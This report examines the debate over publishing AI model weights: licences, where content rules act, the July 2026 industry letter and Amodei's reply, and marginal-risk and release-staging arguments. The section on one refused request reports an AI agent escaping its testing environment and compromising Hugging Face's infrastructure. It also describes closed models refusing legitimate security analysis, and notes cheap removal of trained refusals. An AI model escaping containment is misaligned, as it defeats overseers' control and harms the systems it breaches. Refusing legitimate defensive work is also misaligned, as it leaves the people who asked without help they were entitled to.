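# Open-weight and closed AI models: the release debate, adult content and Chinese competition

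## What open-weight and closed models are, and where content rules act

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train the model, the developer runs text and other data through it, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. A model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of weights, and the file can take up several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Anyone with the file and powerful enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

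A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, so users can reach it only through servers run by the developer or a licensed partner. Anthropic's Claude models work this way, and customers use them through an app or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the training data and code are public. Some companies offer both kinds. OpenAI sells access to its main GPT models, but in August 2025 it also published the weights of two smaller ones under the name gpt-oss, its first open release since GPT-2, as Fortune (2025) reported. RedMonk, in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, classed 51% of the 96 models it was tracking in 2026 as open in some form.

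### What downloaded weights allow

A person with the weights can run the model on their own machine, so prompts and answers never leave it. This matters most to organisations that cannot share their data with outsiders. The OECD's *AI openness* gives healthcare and national security as examples.

How practical it is to run an open-weight model locally depends on the model's size. The smaller gpt-oss model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which some consumer laptops have, and the larger one fits on a single NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU), as Jackson reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019* (2025). Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters (another word for weights), runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).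 Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and RedMonk considers it impractical to run locally.

Models with under one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and models with over 100 billion account for 1%, the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Many of the small models sort or search text and cannot hold a conversation, so the 83% figure is a poor guide to how many people chat with a model at home.

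A self-run model runs on hardware the user controls. People without that hardware can use a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers. A rented cloud server falls somewhere between the two, because the customer controls the model but the cloud company's terms still cover what runs on the machine. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, users could reach it through Baseten, Groq, Together AI and four other platforms without downloading anything.

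Anyone who holds the weights can also change the model. They can do this by fine-tuning, which is further training, usually on a fairly small set of examples, that changes how an existing model behaves. For example, fine-tuning can make a model write in a law firm's house style or produce a kind of fiction that the original developer would not allow. One popular technique, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. AI Central says the work takes hours on one high-end GPU. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

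Closed providers sometimes sell fine-tuning as a service, but they run the training and keep the resulting model. Thinking Machines Lab, a US developer, began this way with a model it introduced in November 2026. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could fine-tune the model on the company's platform from the first day but would be able to download their altered versions only once the company published the weights.

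Users can also keep running a model they have downloaded, whereas closed providers retire old models. AI Central wrote that when Anthropic retired two Claude models in June 2026, every application that relied on them had to migrate or break, while organisations running their own copies of open-weight models faced no such deadline. But developers cannot recall a copy once somebody else has it. Thinking Machines Lab, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), calls release irreversible, and much of the argument over publishing weights depends on this.

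Distillation, by contrast, doesn't require access to a model's weights. A developer trains one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Companies do this with their own products. RedMonk lists Google's Gemma as a distillation of Gemini, and Anthropic's Haiku as a distillation of Opus. A competitor can also distill a closed model by buying access and recording its output, which closed providers try to prevent through their terms of service. Keeping the weights private therefore only partly protects a model's abilities from being copied.

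### Open source and licences

People often use "open source" too loosely, for any downloadable model. The Open Source Initiative, on its page *ATO 2026* (2026), summarises its definition of open-source AI as the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system. Studying a system properly requires knowing how its developer made it, so the definition also calls for the training code and a detailed account of the training data. Very few developers provide these. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe. A few projects disclose more, including OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers.

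Without the training data, an organisation cannot audit it for bias or assess its own exposure to copyright claims, as AI Central points out. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, replies that most users do not need to reproduce a model to deploy and customise it cheaply. Frank's view is more useful for content rules, because anyone with the weights can run and retrain a model, and withholding the data gives the developer no control over either.

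The licence sets the legal terms of a download. Apache 2.0 and MIT, two permissive licences from the software world, allow nearly any use, commercial or private. The gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma 4 carry Apache 2.0. Developers of some larger models now write their own licences, and the limits they add are mostly about money. The one that Moonshot AI attached to Kimi K3 lets anyone run, fine-tune and sell copies of the model, with two main conditions:

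- A company that sells access to language models, and whose total revenue (with its affiliates) exceeds $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Purely internal use is exempt from both. The licence's only rule on content is that users must obey applicable laws. The French developer Mistral set a stricter commercial limit for Devstral 2, a coding model. The model's licence grants no rights to companies with monthly revenue above $20 million, as the software developer Simon Willison noted.

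Meta's Llama licences cover content through an acceptable use policy, which Meta describes as restrictions to help ensure responsible use. The policy can support a legal claim against a company that breaks it, but it cannot block a request, and Meta cannot see what a person does with a copy at home. The policy's legal basis is also uncertain, because licences of this type depend on copyright, and RedMonk notes that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights.

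### Where a rule can act

A content policy is a provider's set of rules on what its model may produce and for whom. The rules only work if they are enforced, which can happen in the model's training, at the company that hosts the model, or in the application people use.

Content rules first act in training, when developers teach their models, including open-weight ones, to decline certain requests. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow its Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, using methods similar to those behind its closed reasoning models of the time. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public. The refusals a model learns in training are stored in its weights, so customers of a third-party host that runs the model unaltered get them, as does anyone who runs it at home. But a home user can fine-tune the refusals away or download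 a version from which someone else has already removed them.

The host has a different set of tools. It can screen prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. It can log activity, ban accounts, check identity documents, or use age prediction, which means estimating from an account's behaviour whether the user is under 18. With a closed model, the developer is usually also the host, so one company sets the policy in both places. (The adult mode that OpenAI announced in 2025, which was to let users judged to be adults receive sexual content, depends on this kind of control over accounts.)

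The OECD distinguishes a model's developer, which trains it, from its provider, which hosts it. With an open-weight model, these can be different companies, and some companies only host models that others have made. The developer's filters and account bans do not come with the download, so each host decides what to put in their place. Meta warns Llama users that hosting providers may have their own terms. The same weights can therefore be available under several content policies at once. When people run the model themselves, no host filters content, bans accounts or does the monitoring that might reveal misuse.

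Applications such as school tutors, companion chatbots and customer-service assistants run on top of a model. An application's maker writes standing instructions for the model, adds filters and decides who may sign up. The maker controls these rules whether the model is closed or open, so they remain in place when the model changes. But they cover only that application's users. Someone who runs a model privately also chooses or writes the application, and can switch off any rules it contains.

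There is little disagreement about these mechanics. The OECD holds that once weights are released, control over how people use the model is effectively lost. Frank, who opposes restrictions on open models, relays biosecurity researchers' similar point that outsiders can remove the safeguards around a model and modify those inside it, and disputes only how much danger follows. However, trained refusals still work on users who don't alter the model, even after the weights are published.

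### One refused request

In 2026, an AI agent running on OpenAI models escaped its testing environment, got onto the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face turned to a closed model to analyse the attack, but the request triggered the model's safety guardrails, which blocked the analysis, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*. Records of a real break-in look a lot like the material someone would use to plan one, so a safeguard has little basis for distinguishing a defender from an attacker. The block could have come from the model's training or from a filter around it, and Hugging Face could change neither.

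So Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai and ran it on its own infrastructure. The model completed the analysis, and the sensitive data stayed in-house. With no outside host or application involved, the only rules that applied were those Z.ai had trained into the weights, and they did not prevent the work. If they had, the company could have retrained the model, as it had the staff and hardware to do so.

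Hugging Face could also have sent the request to a third-party host running the same Z.ai model. The trained behaviour would have been the same, so the model would probably have answered. But some hosts might have had filters that blocked the request, and using any of them would have meant sending the attack data to another company.

The path is the same for a novelist who wants an explicit scene between two adult characters. A closed provider that bans sexual content will refuse, while hosts of open-weight models vary in what they allow. If the novelist runs the model, the only barrier is the refusals trained into it, which other people may have already removed. But Hugging Face had engineers and servers, which the novelist, like most people whom a chatbot refuses, lacks.

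### Who releases what

Few developers have kept to one approach. Meta built its AI reputation on the open Llama models, then released the closed Muse Spark in April 2026. In August it returned to open weights, announcing Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0 (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). The much larger Muse Spark Open followed in October, though Meta still lists a hosted Muse Spark 1.3 among its products. Z.ai released GLM-5 under the MIT licence but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3 in September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. Alibaba now sets its licence terms by model size, with a standard open-source licence for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a commercially restrictive one for the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Mistral's newest open release, a small search model, is under Apache 2.0, according to the *Open source* page of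 the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. The table shows the position as of December 2026.

| Developer | Approach | Open weights, with licence where known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed (GPT-6 family), plus smaller open models | gpt-oss, Apache 2.0 | OpenAI, AI Central |
| Anthropic | Closed (Claude) | None | Frank |
| Google | Closed (Gemini), plus smaller open models | Gemma 4, Apache 2.0 | AI Central |
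| Meta | Both | Muse Spark Open, own licence; Muse Glimmer, Apache 2.0; Llama 4, own licence | Meta, Davison |
| xAI | Closed (Grok), with some versions opened | Grok-1 (2024) and Grok 2.5 (2025), as of late 2025 | – |
| Mistral | Both | Devstral 2, revenue cap; Clipstral, Apache 2.0 | Willison, AIAIAI.FYI |
| NVIDIA | Open | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 华尔街见闻 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Open, sometimes after a hosted trial | Inkling; Inkling 2 Small, promised for November under Apache 2.0 | Thinking Machines Lab |
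| DeepSeek | Open | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Frank |
| Alibaba | Mostly open | Qwen3.8-27B, Apache 2.0; larger Qwen3.8-Max, restricted | RedMonk |
| Moonshot AI | Mostly open | Kimi K3, own licence | Moonshot AI |
| Z.ai | Mostly open | GLM-5.3, own licence | Interconnects |

This leaves two questions. The first is whether developers should publish the weights of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability available at the time), given that no one can recall them once they are released and anyone can alter them. The second is what content rules achieve at companies that keep their weights private, when a user they refuse can take the same request to an open-weight model.

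## The arguments for and against releasing frontier weights

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter urging US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, as Constantin reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3 eight days earlier, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July. Together, the letter (Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026)) and the reply cover most of the arguments about publishing weights. But both discuss open weights in general, and some of the arguments change for frontier models.

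### The case for release

Most organisations cannot afford to train an advanced model, and a closed provider's charges mount up for heavy users. Published weights spare them the cost of training and can lower the cost of use. The signatories conclude that publication gives start-ups, universities and public bodies AI they could not otherwise afford. This is a good argument for open models in general but a weaker one for frontier models. The signatories themselves advise organisations to keep frontier-scale models for the hardest problems and use smaller, specialised ones for everyday work, and few people object to publishing small models. The biggest open models are also expensive to run. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (the chips that run AI models) for Kimi K3. A small hospital could therefore download the weights and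 have no means of using them.

Open weights should also increase competition. If many companies can host, adapt and sell the same model, they have to compete on price and service, and closed providers have to take those prices into account. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) accept this for products built on top of models, but doubt that it holds further up the supply chain, where models are trained and chips are made. They estimate that the computing time to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 prices, and everyone who runs a downloaded model still buys chips from the same few suppliers.

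A third argument for release is that customers who hold the weights do not depend on one company's prices, rules or retirement dates. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open weights help vehicles and rescue drones, which cannot always wait for an answer from a distant server. For content rules, the most important version of the argument comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who point out that a closed developer alone decides what behaviour is acceptable for all its users, whereas people with the weights can decide for themselves. But weights give the same freedom to people with harmful aims. Lawful users also take on work that a provider would otherwise do, such as securing and maintaining the system.

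The signatories also argue that openness makes AI safer. They say closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas anyone with the weights can examine a model and help to correct its weaknesses, as programmers do with open-source software. Kapoor and colleagues agree that some safety research needs the weights, though other work, such as tracing a bias to its origin, needs training data that developers rarely publish. The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. People who run a program usually want a security fix because the flaw endangers them, but someone who wants to use a model to attack others will keep the uncorrected version.

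The letter's most concrete argument is that defenders need comparable models that they control, because attackers already use advanced AI and closed models sometimes refuse legitimate security work. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits this argument well. Closed models refused to help with much of the company's analysis, and Brookings identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. However, Commey points out that nobody ran a matched comparison or measured how often such refusals happen. The incident shows that defenders need access, but a developer can provide it without publishing the weights, by authorising identified emergency responders to use a closed model with fewer restrictions or giving them a copy to run privately.

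The last argument for release is about concentration of power. If frontier AI becomes as necessary as electricity, the few companies that control it will decide how much everyone else pays for it and what they may do with it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls this outcome "digital feudalism", and Brookings adds that dominant providers could shape regulation to keep out competitors. Unlike the argument from cost, this one is stronger at the frontier, because an older open model is a poor substitute when the newest capabilities decide who succeeds. But frontier open models also come from a few rich companies. AI Frontiers concedes that those companies may publish only for a time, and Meta switched to a closed model in April 2026.

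### The case against release

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, which is the basis of the main objection to release. Tests before release can miss a dangerous ability, and users may find new ways to draw one out months later. A closed provider can then update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that an open-weight developer can do neither for copies that people have already downloaded. Taking down the official files doesn't help much, because users can share copies.

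Waiting therefore has an advantage, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot withdraw one it has already published. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes everything a developer does before release matter more. Irreversibility is a reason for care, but on its own it doesn't show that release is wrong. Delay deprives people of any help the model would have given them in the meantime. Irreversibility also protects users, since neither a company nor a government can take back a model that users already have.

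Another argument against release is that users can remove a model's safeguards. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the trained refusals from a large Llama 2 model for under $200. A developer's safety tests apply to the model it published and may be a poor guide to the modified versions people run. Defenders of release reply that users also trick closed models into breaking their rules. Researchers have removed a closed model's refusals through its developer's own fine-tuning service, though in that case the provider could detect the attack and cut off access. Commey adds that removable safeguards still deter casual users who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

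Finally, developers cannot see what people do with an open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues note that dedicated model hosts know which model they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. Monitoring has limits on closed services too, because the developer may not be able to tell whether a request to find a flaw in a program comes from its owner or a thief. Many lawful users also prefer not to be observed.

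### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In *Our position on open-weights models*, which Anthropic published, Amodei writes that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this risk, because the most dangerous model might be given only to an army. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks, or that models' own aims will go wrong. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this second risk than closed ones, but that barring US businesses from using them would not reduce it, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

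Amodei proposes three measures instead: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation of American models, and requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The table compares his position with the letter's.

| Issue | The letter | Amodei |
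|---|---|---|
| Access and customer control | Open weights improve both | Agrees |
| Competition | Open weights strengthen it | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Recall | Developers lose control of weights after release | Agrees |
| A ban on open weights | Opposes it | Opposes it |
| Distillation | A legitimate technique; targeted legal measures for unlawful copying | Agrees on targeted measures; wants a crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
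| Safety rules | Testing, with protections tied to demonstrated harms | Mandatory testing before release, above a capability threshold |
| Developing safeguards | Openness helps | Not necessarily; the opposite is at least as likely |
| Attack and defence | Open models strengthen defenders | Broad access may help attackers more, especially in biology |

The sharpest policy difference is over when the government should act. Rules tied to demonstrated harms would come after some harm had occurred, or at least after there was good evidence of it. Amodei wants developers to test for harms that nobody has yet caused, because released weights cannot be withdrawn if a harm turns out to be real.

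The letter had 25 signatories on 24 July and 50 by 26 July, by which time Google and OpenAI had joined, according to IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists 235 as of 2 August, and a later version that month listed about 270. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, signed between 26 July and 2 August. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

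Critics accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, since good free alternatives threaten the income of a company that publishes no weights. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, made the same point about OpenAI before it signed, and noted that both companies were preparing to go public at valuations that rested on closed models. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. He also wants the testing rule to cover closed models, including Anthropic's own.

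His answer deals well with the accusation about a ban, but less well with the suspicion that testing would favour closed companies. If a closed model does badly in a test, its developer can add a filter or limit who uses it, while an open-weight developer has to fix the problem in the weights or not publish. AI Frontiers made a similar complaint in 2025 about licensing and liability rules, which are easier to meet for companies that keep control of their models. But this difference in control is also why open release may be riskier, so an unequal burden doesn't prove that the safety concern is a pretext.

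The signatories have interests of their own. 吕 observes that more open models mean more demand for Nvidia's chips, that Microsoft can rent out computers to run the models, and that Meta's free models weaken rivals that charge subscriptions. 钟 reported in *一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (2026) that Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, asked when Nvidia would open its CUDA software and Microsoft its Windows and Office. Google and OpenAI also rely on closed models but signed the letter, which does not commit any signatory to publishing anything. Commey's analysis of incentives applies to both camps. A company that profits from restriction may restrict too much, and one that profits from wide adoption may release too much if other people bear the harm.

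### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The signatories assume that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. This is plausible in computer security, where both sides look for the same flaws. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in automated flaw-finding, since defenders could use them to find and fix flaws first. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. After a flaw is found, somebody also has to write the repair, check it and get it installed on every affected machine.

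Amodei offers biology as a counterexample. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He compares that defensive effort to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, defenders would need far more time than attackers even if both had the same model.

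The main objection is that a model's advice is only one part of making a weapon. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be the major barrier, and that stronger controls might lie later in the process. For example, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests. AI Frontiers went further in August 2025 and argued that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim applied to the models of the time, and each new generation needs its own test. Screening would also have to improve before a dangerous model was released, since nobody could withdraw the model afterwards.

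Commey's paper makes the disagreement more precise by asking whom withholding a model would delay. People without access to a model may still get an adequate substitute by building one, stealing one, distilling a hosted model or downloading a foreign release. Commey gives each group a rate, λ, at which it finds a substitute. After *t* years, the probability that the group still lacks one is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives the capability to everyone immediately, so the expected gain from release, measured at that date, is

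gain = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group. In Commey's illustrative baseline, skilled adversaries need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute (λ = 0.95) and ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years (λ = 0.70). If the model is equally useful to both, with q set at 1, the gain after one year is 0.39 for the adversaries and 0.50 for the defenders. Withholding the model would hurt the defenders more, because the adversaries were more likely to have found another one.

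An amateur with no prospect of finding a substitute has a λ close to zero and gains nearly the full 1. So the claim that bad actors will get the technology anyway may be true of a foreign intelligence service but not of a lone attacker. The comparison between adversaries and defenders can also reverse. If λ is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. The equation also leaves out how much harm or protection each group produces with what it gains, which could be the deciding factor in biology.

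Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them. Giving selected defenders early access before public release was best in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These figures are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Closed access was best in 7.7% of cases in a narrower range and 32.3% in a wider one. Commey's model is useful for identifying which facts would settle the argument, but nobody has measured the real rates at which attackers and defenders find substitutes.

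### Marginal risk

Much of this debate depends on what would happen without the release. Kapoor and colleagues call the difference marginal risk. As a formula:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Both terms take account of the tools, models and defences that people have anyway. A model that explains something already on Wikipedia may be discussing a dangerous subject without adding to the danger. To assess a release, the paper proposes six steps:

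1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found gaps in six. In their own analysis, they found low marginal risk in automated flaw-finding but considerable risk in sexual images of real people made without consent. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, then share those models with people who had no technical skill.

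An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose existing tools lead to 4 units of harm a month, rising to 10 once anyone publishes a more capable model. A developer has such a model and expects a rival to publish an equal one in four months. The developer is considering the harm over the next 24 months.

| What happens | Months at 4 units | Months at 10 units | Total harm |
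|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes now | 0 | 24 | 240 |
| It withholds, and the rival publishes after four months | 4 | 20 | 216 |
| It withholds, and nobody else publishes | 24 | 0 | 96 |

If the rival is certain to publish, the marginal risk of publishing now is 240 − 216, or 24 units. If nobody else would publish, it is 240 − 96, or 144 units, which is six times as much. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the rival will publish in month four and otherwise never will, the expected marginal risk is 84 units. A forecast about another company's plans can therefore matter more than anything the developer learns by testing its own model.

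The rival's release reduces the benefits of publishing now in the same way. Publishing now adds only four months of benefit, because the rival's equal model would provide the same benefit after that. To be consistent, a developer that accounts for the rival's release when estimating the harm must also do so when estimating the benefit.

Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. Companies still use the idea in real decisions. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before publishing it, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. If a model surpasses everything available, including closed models, there is no equivalent to compare it with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore reserves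 the most intensive testing, outside audits and later monitoring for open releases that exceed the closed frontier.

### When every developer expects a rival to publish

Now suppose that five developers have equal models, and each expects at least one of the others to publish within four months. Each calculates a marginal risk of 24 units, judges this tolerable, and publishes. Total harm over the 24 months is 240 units, compared with 96 if all five had held back. None of the developers counted the full 144 extra units. If all five publish on the same day, each can correctly say that its release made no difference, because the other four would have had the same effect.

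The reasoning fails because each developer treats the others' behaviour as fixed, when the others are deciding in the same way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned that each company could be reckless partly because it expects its competitors to be. A developer that announces it will publish its weights can also give the next developer a reason to do the same.

Company policies already contain versions of this argument. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered rivals' models in some way. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's policy allowed a similar change, provided that the company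 confirmed the facts, announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival. These provisions mostly concern weakening a model's safeguards. Publishing weights goes further, because the developer gives up all the protections that only a host can apply.

Williams and colleagues describe how standards can fall suddenly, when one careless company sets a new minimum that its competitors quickly match, or gradually, when many companies each add a little risk that seems acceptable when judged alone. If every release is 5% riskier than the riskiest model before it, ten releases raise risk by 63%. To keep this cumulative increase visible, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are comparing a model with the world before modern AI or with the latest models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)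 notes that the industry has no shared baseline.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes the bluntest criticism. It compares the marginal-risk argument to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, which a second, equally careless laboratory would not excuse. A reader corrected the post's rough claim that one developer in three accounts for about a third of the danger. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building AI that could kill everyone and a 90% chance of failing to make it safe, and the first to build it decides the outcome. The third developer then raises the chance of catastrophe only from 86.4% to 89.3%. The correction is right, but it also shows that a marginal risk of under three percentage points can accompany a total risk of almost 90%.

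The argument is much stronger once the rival has published its model. Holding back can no longer prevent that release, and the developer can examine the rival's model instead of guessing about it. Even then, Williams and colleagues say misuse risk stays the same only if bad actors know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A famous company's release could still add risk by reaching people who had never heard of the rival's model.

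### Tiered, delayed and vetted release

Several proposals lie between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open, while those above a danger threshold would go only to approved users or remain closed. Toh and Jain propose three tiers: open models for learning, research models with checks that increase with capability, and frontier systems that nobody can download freely. An official body would assess each system's capability, autonomy, area of use and safety record, then place it in the most restrictive tier indicated by any of the four.

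AI Frontiers takes the opposite default, that powerful models should be open unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Yet the article accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a documented decision. That is close to Amodei's testing proposal, and the two sides mainly disagree about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Özcan and colleagues would withhold a model until there is credible evidence of safety, while AI Frontiers would let the developer publish it. Researchers have measured little about attackers and defenders, so inconclusive results are likely to be common and the choice of default matters a great deal.

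A simpler compromise is to delay the release. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it in 2019, whereas Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after opening hosted access. A delay improves safety most if selected defenders get the model first and use the time to repair weaknesses. Commey calculates the chance that they finish before the public release and before an adversary finds a substitute model. With a one-year delay, the chance is roughly 70% if defenders need about five months on average and adversaries need about a year. If defenders need two years and adversaries three months, it falls to 11%, and extending the delay barely helps. Commey therefore recommends tying release to milestones, such as tested repairs, and not only to a date.

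Some developers effectively delay release by publishing only models that are less capable than their best closed ones. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before the more capable GPT-5. The delay gives outsiders time to learn what models at a given level of capability can do before anyone can download one. AI Frontiers objects that the gap would become permanent, leaving everyone who needs frontier capability dependent on a few companies.

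Vetted access limits a model to people with a good reason to use it. Özcan and colleagues point to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which release sensitive data to approved researchers under security rules. Some users could work in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment with the model without receiving the weights. This would meet many of the needs of researchers and emergency responders, but it would do less to promote competition or reduce concentration of power, since someone still decides who qualifies. Giving approved users the actual weights is also risky, because a single leak makes them public. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, from 2023, to show how hard such limits are to enforce.

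These arrangements apply only to the developers that adopt them. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

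## Laboratory tests of capability and safeguards

The danger a release adds depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, since someone who can already use a better closed model gains little from a weaker open one. It also depends on whether the released model refuses harmful requests and what people could make it do with further training. Laboratories can test all of this, but they don't test the people who might misuse the models.

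### How far open-weight models trail

The research group Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which it would have matched the world's best model. The lag is the time since that date. It averaged four months, slightly more than Epoch's earlier estimate of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

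The result depends on what counts as level. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculated the index many times on random samples of the results and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a lenient test for the open model. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). However, the margins of error around the Kimi and Gemini scores overlap so much that Epoch's rule could count the two models as level. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

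The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI more than eight months, so four months looks like a low estimate. Epoch gives two more reasons to think so. Closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders cannot see. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates a lag of 4–6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months on eight private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by training on web pages that contain them, so the longer estimate is probably the better guide to how a model will do on new work.

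The period Epoch covered ended seven weeks before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington that China was rapidly erasing America's lead. The first scores help explain that alarm. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, counted results on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. It also came third on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

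But a developer chooses which benchmarks to publish. Another blogger, thezvi, noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary, unofficial ECI score fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. He thought its practical performance might be no better than expected for its size. On this evidence, Kimi K3 set a new high for open-weight models without speeding up their progress.

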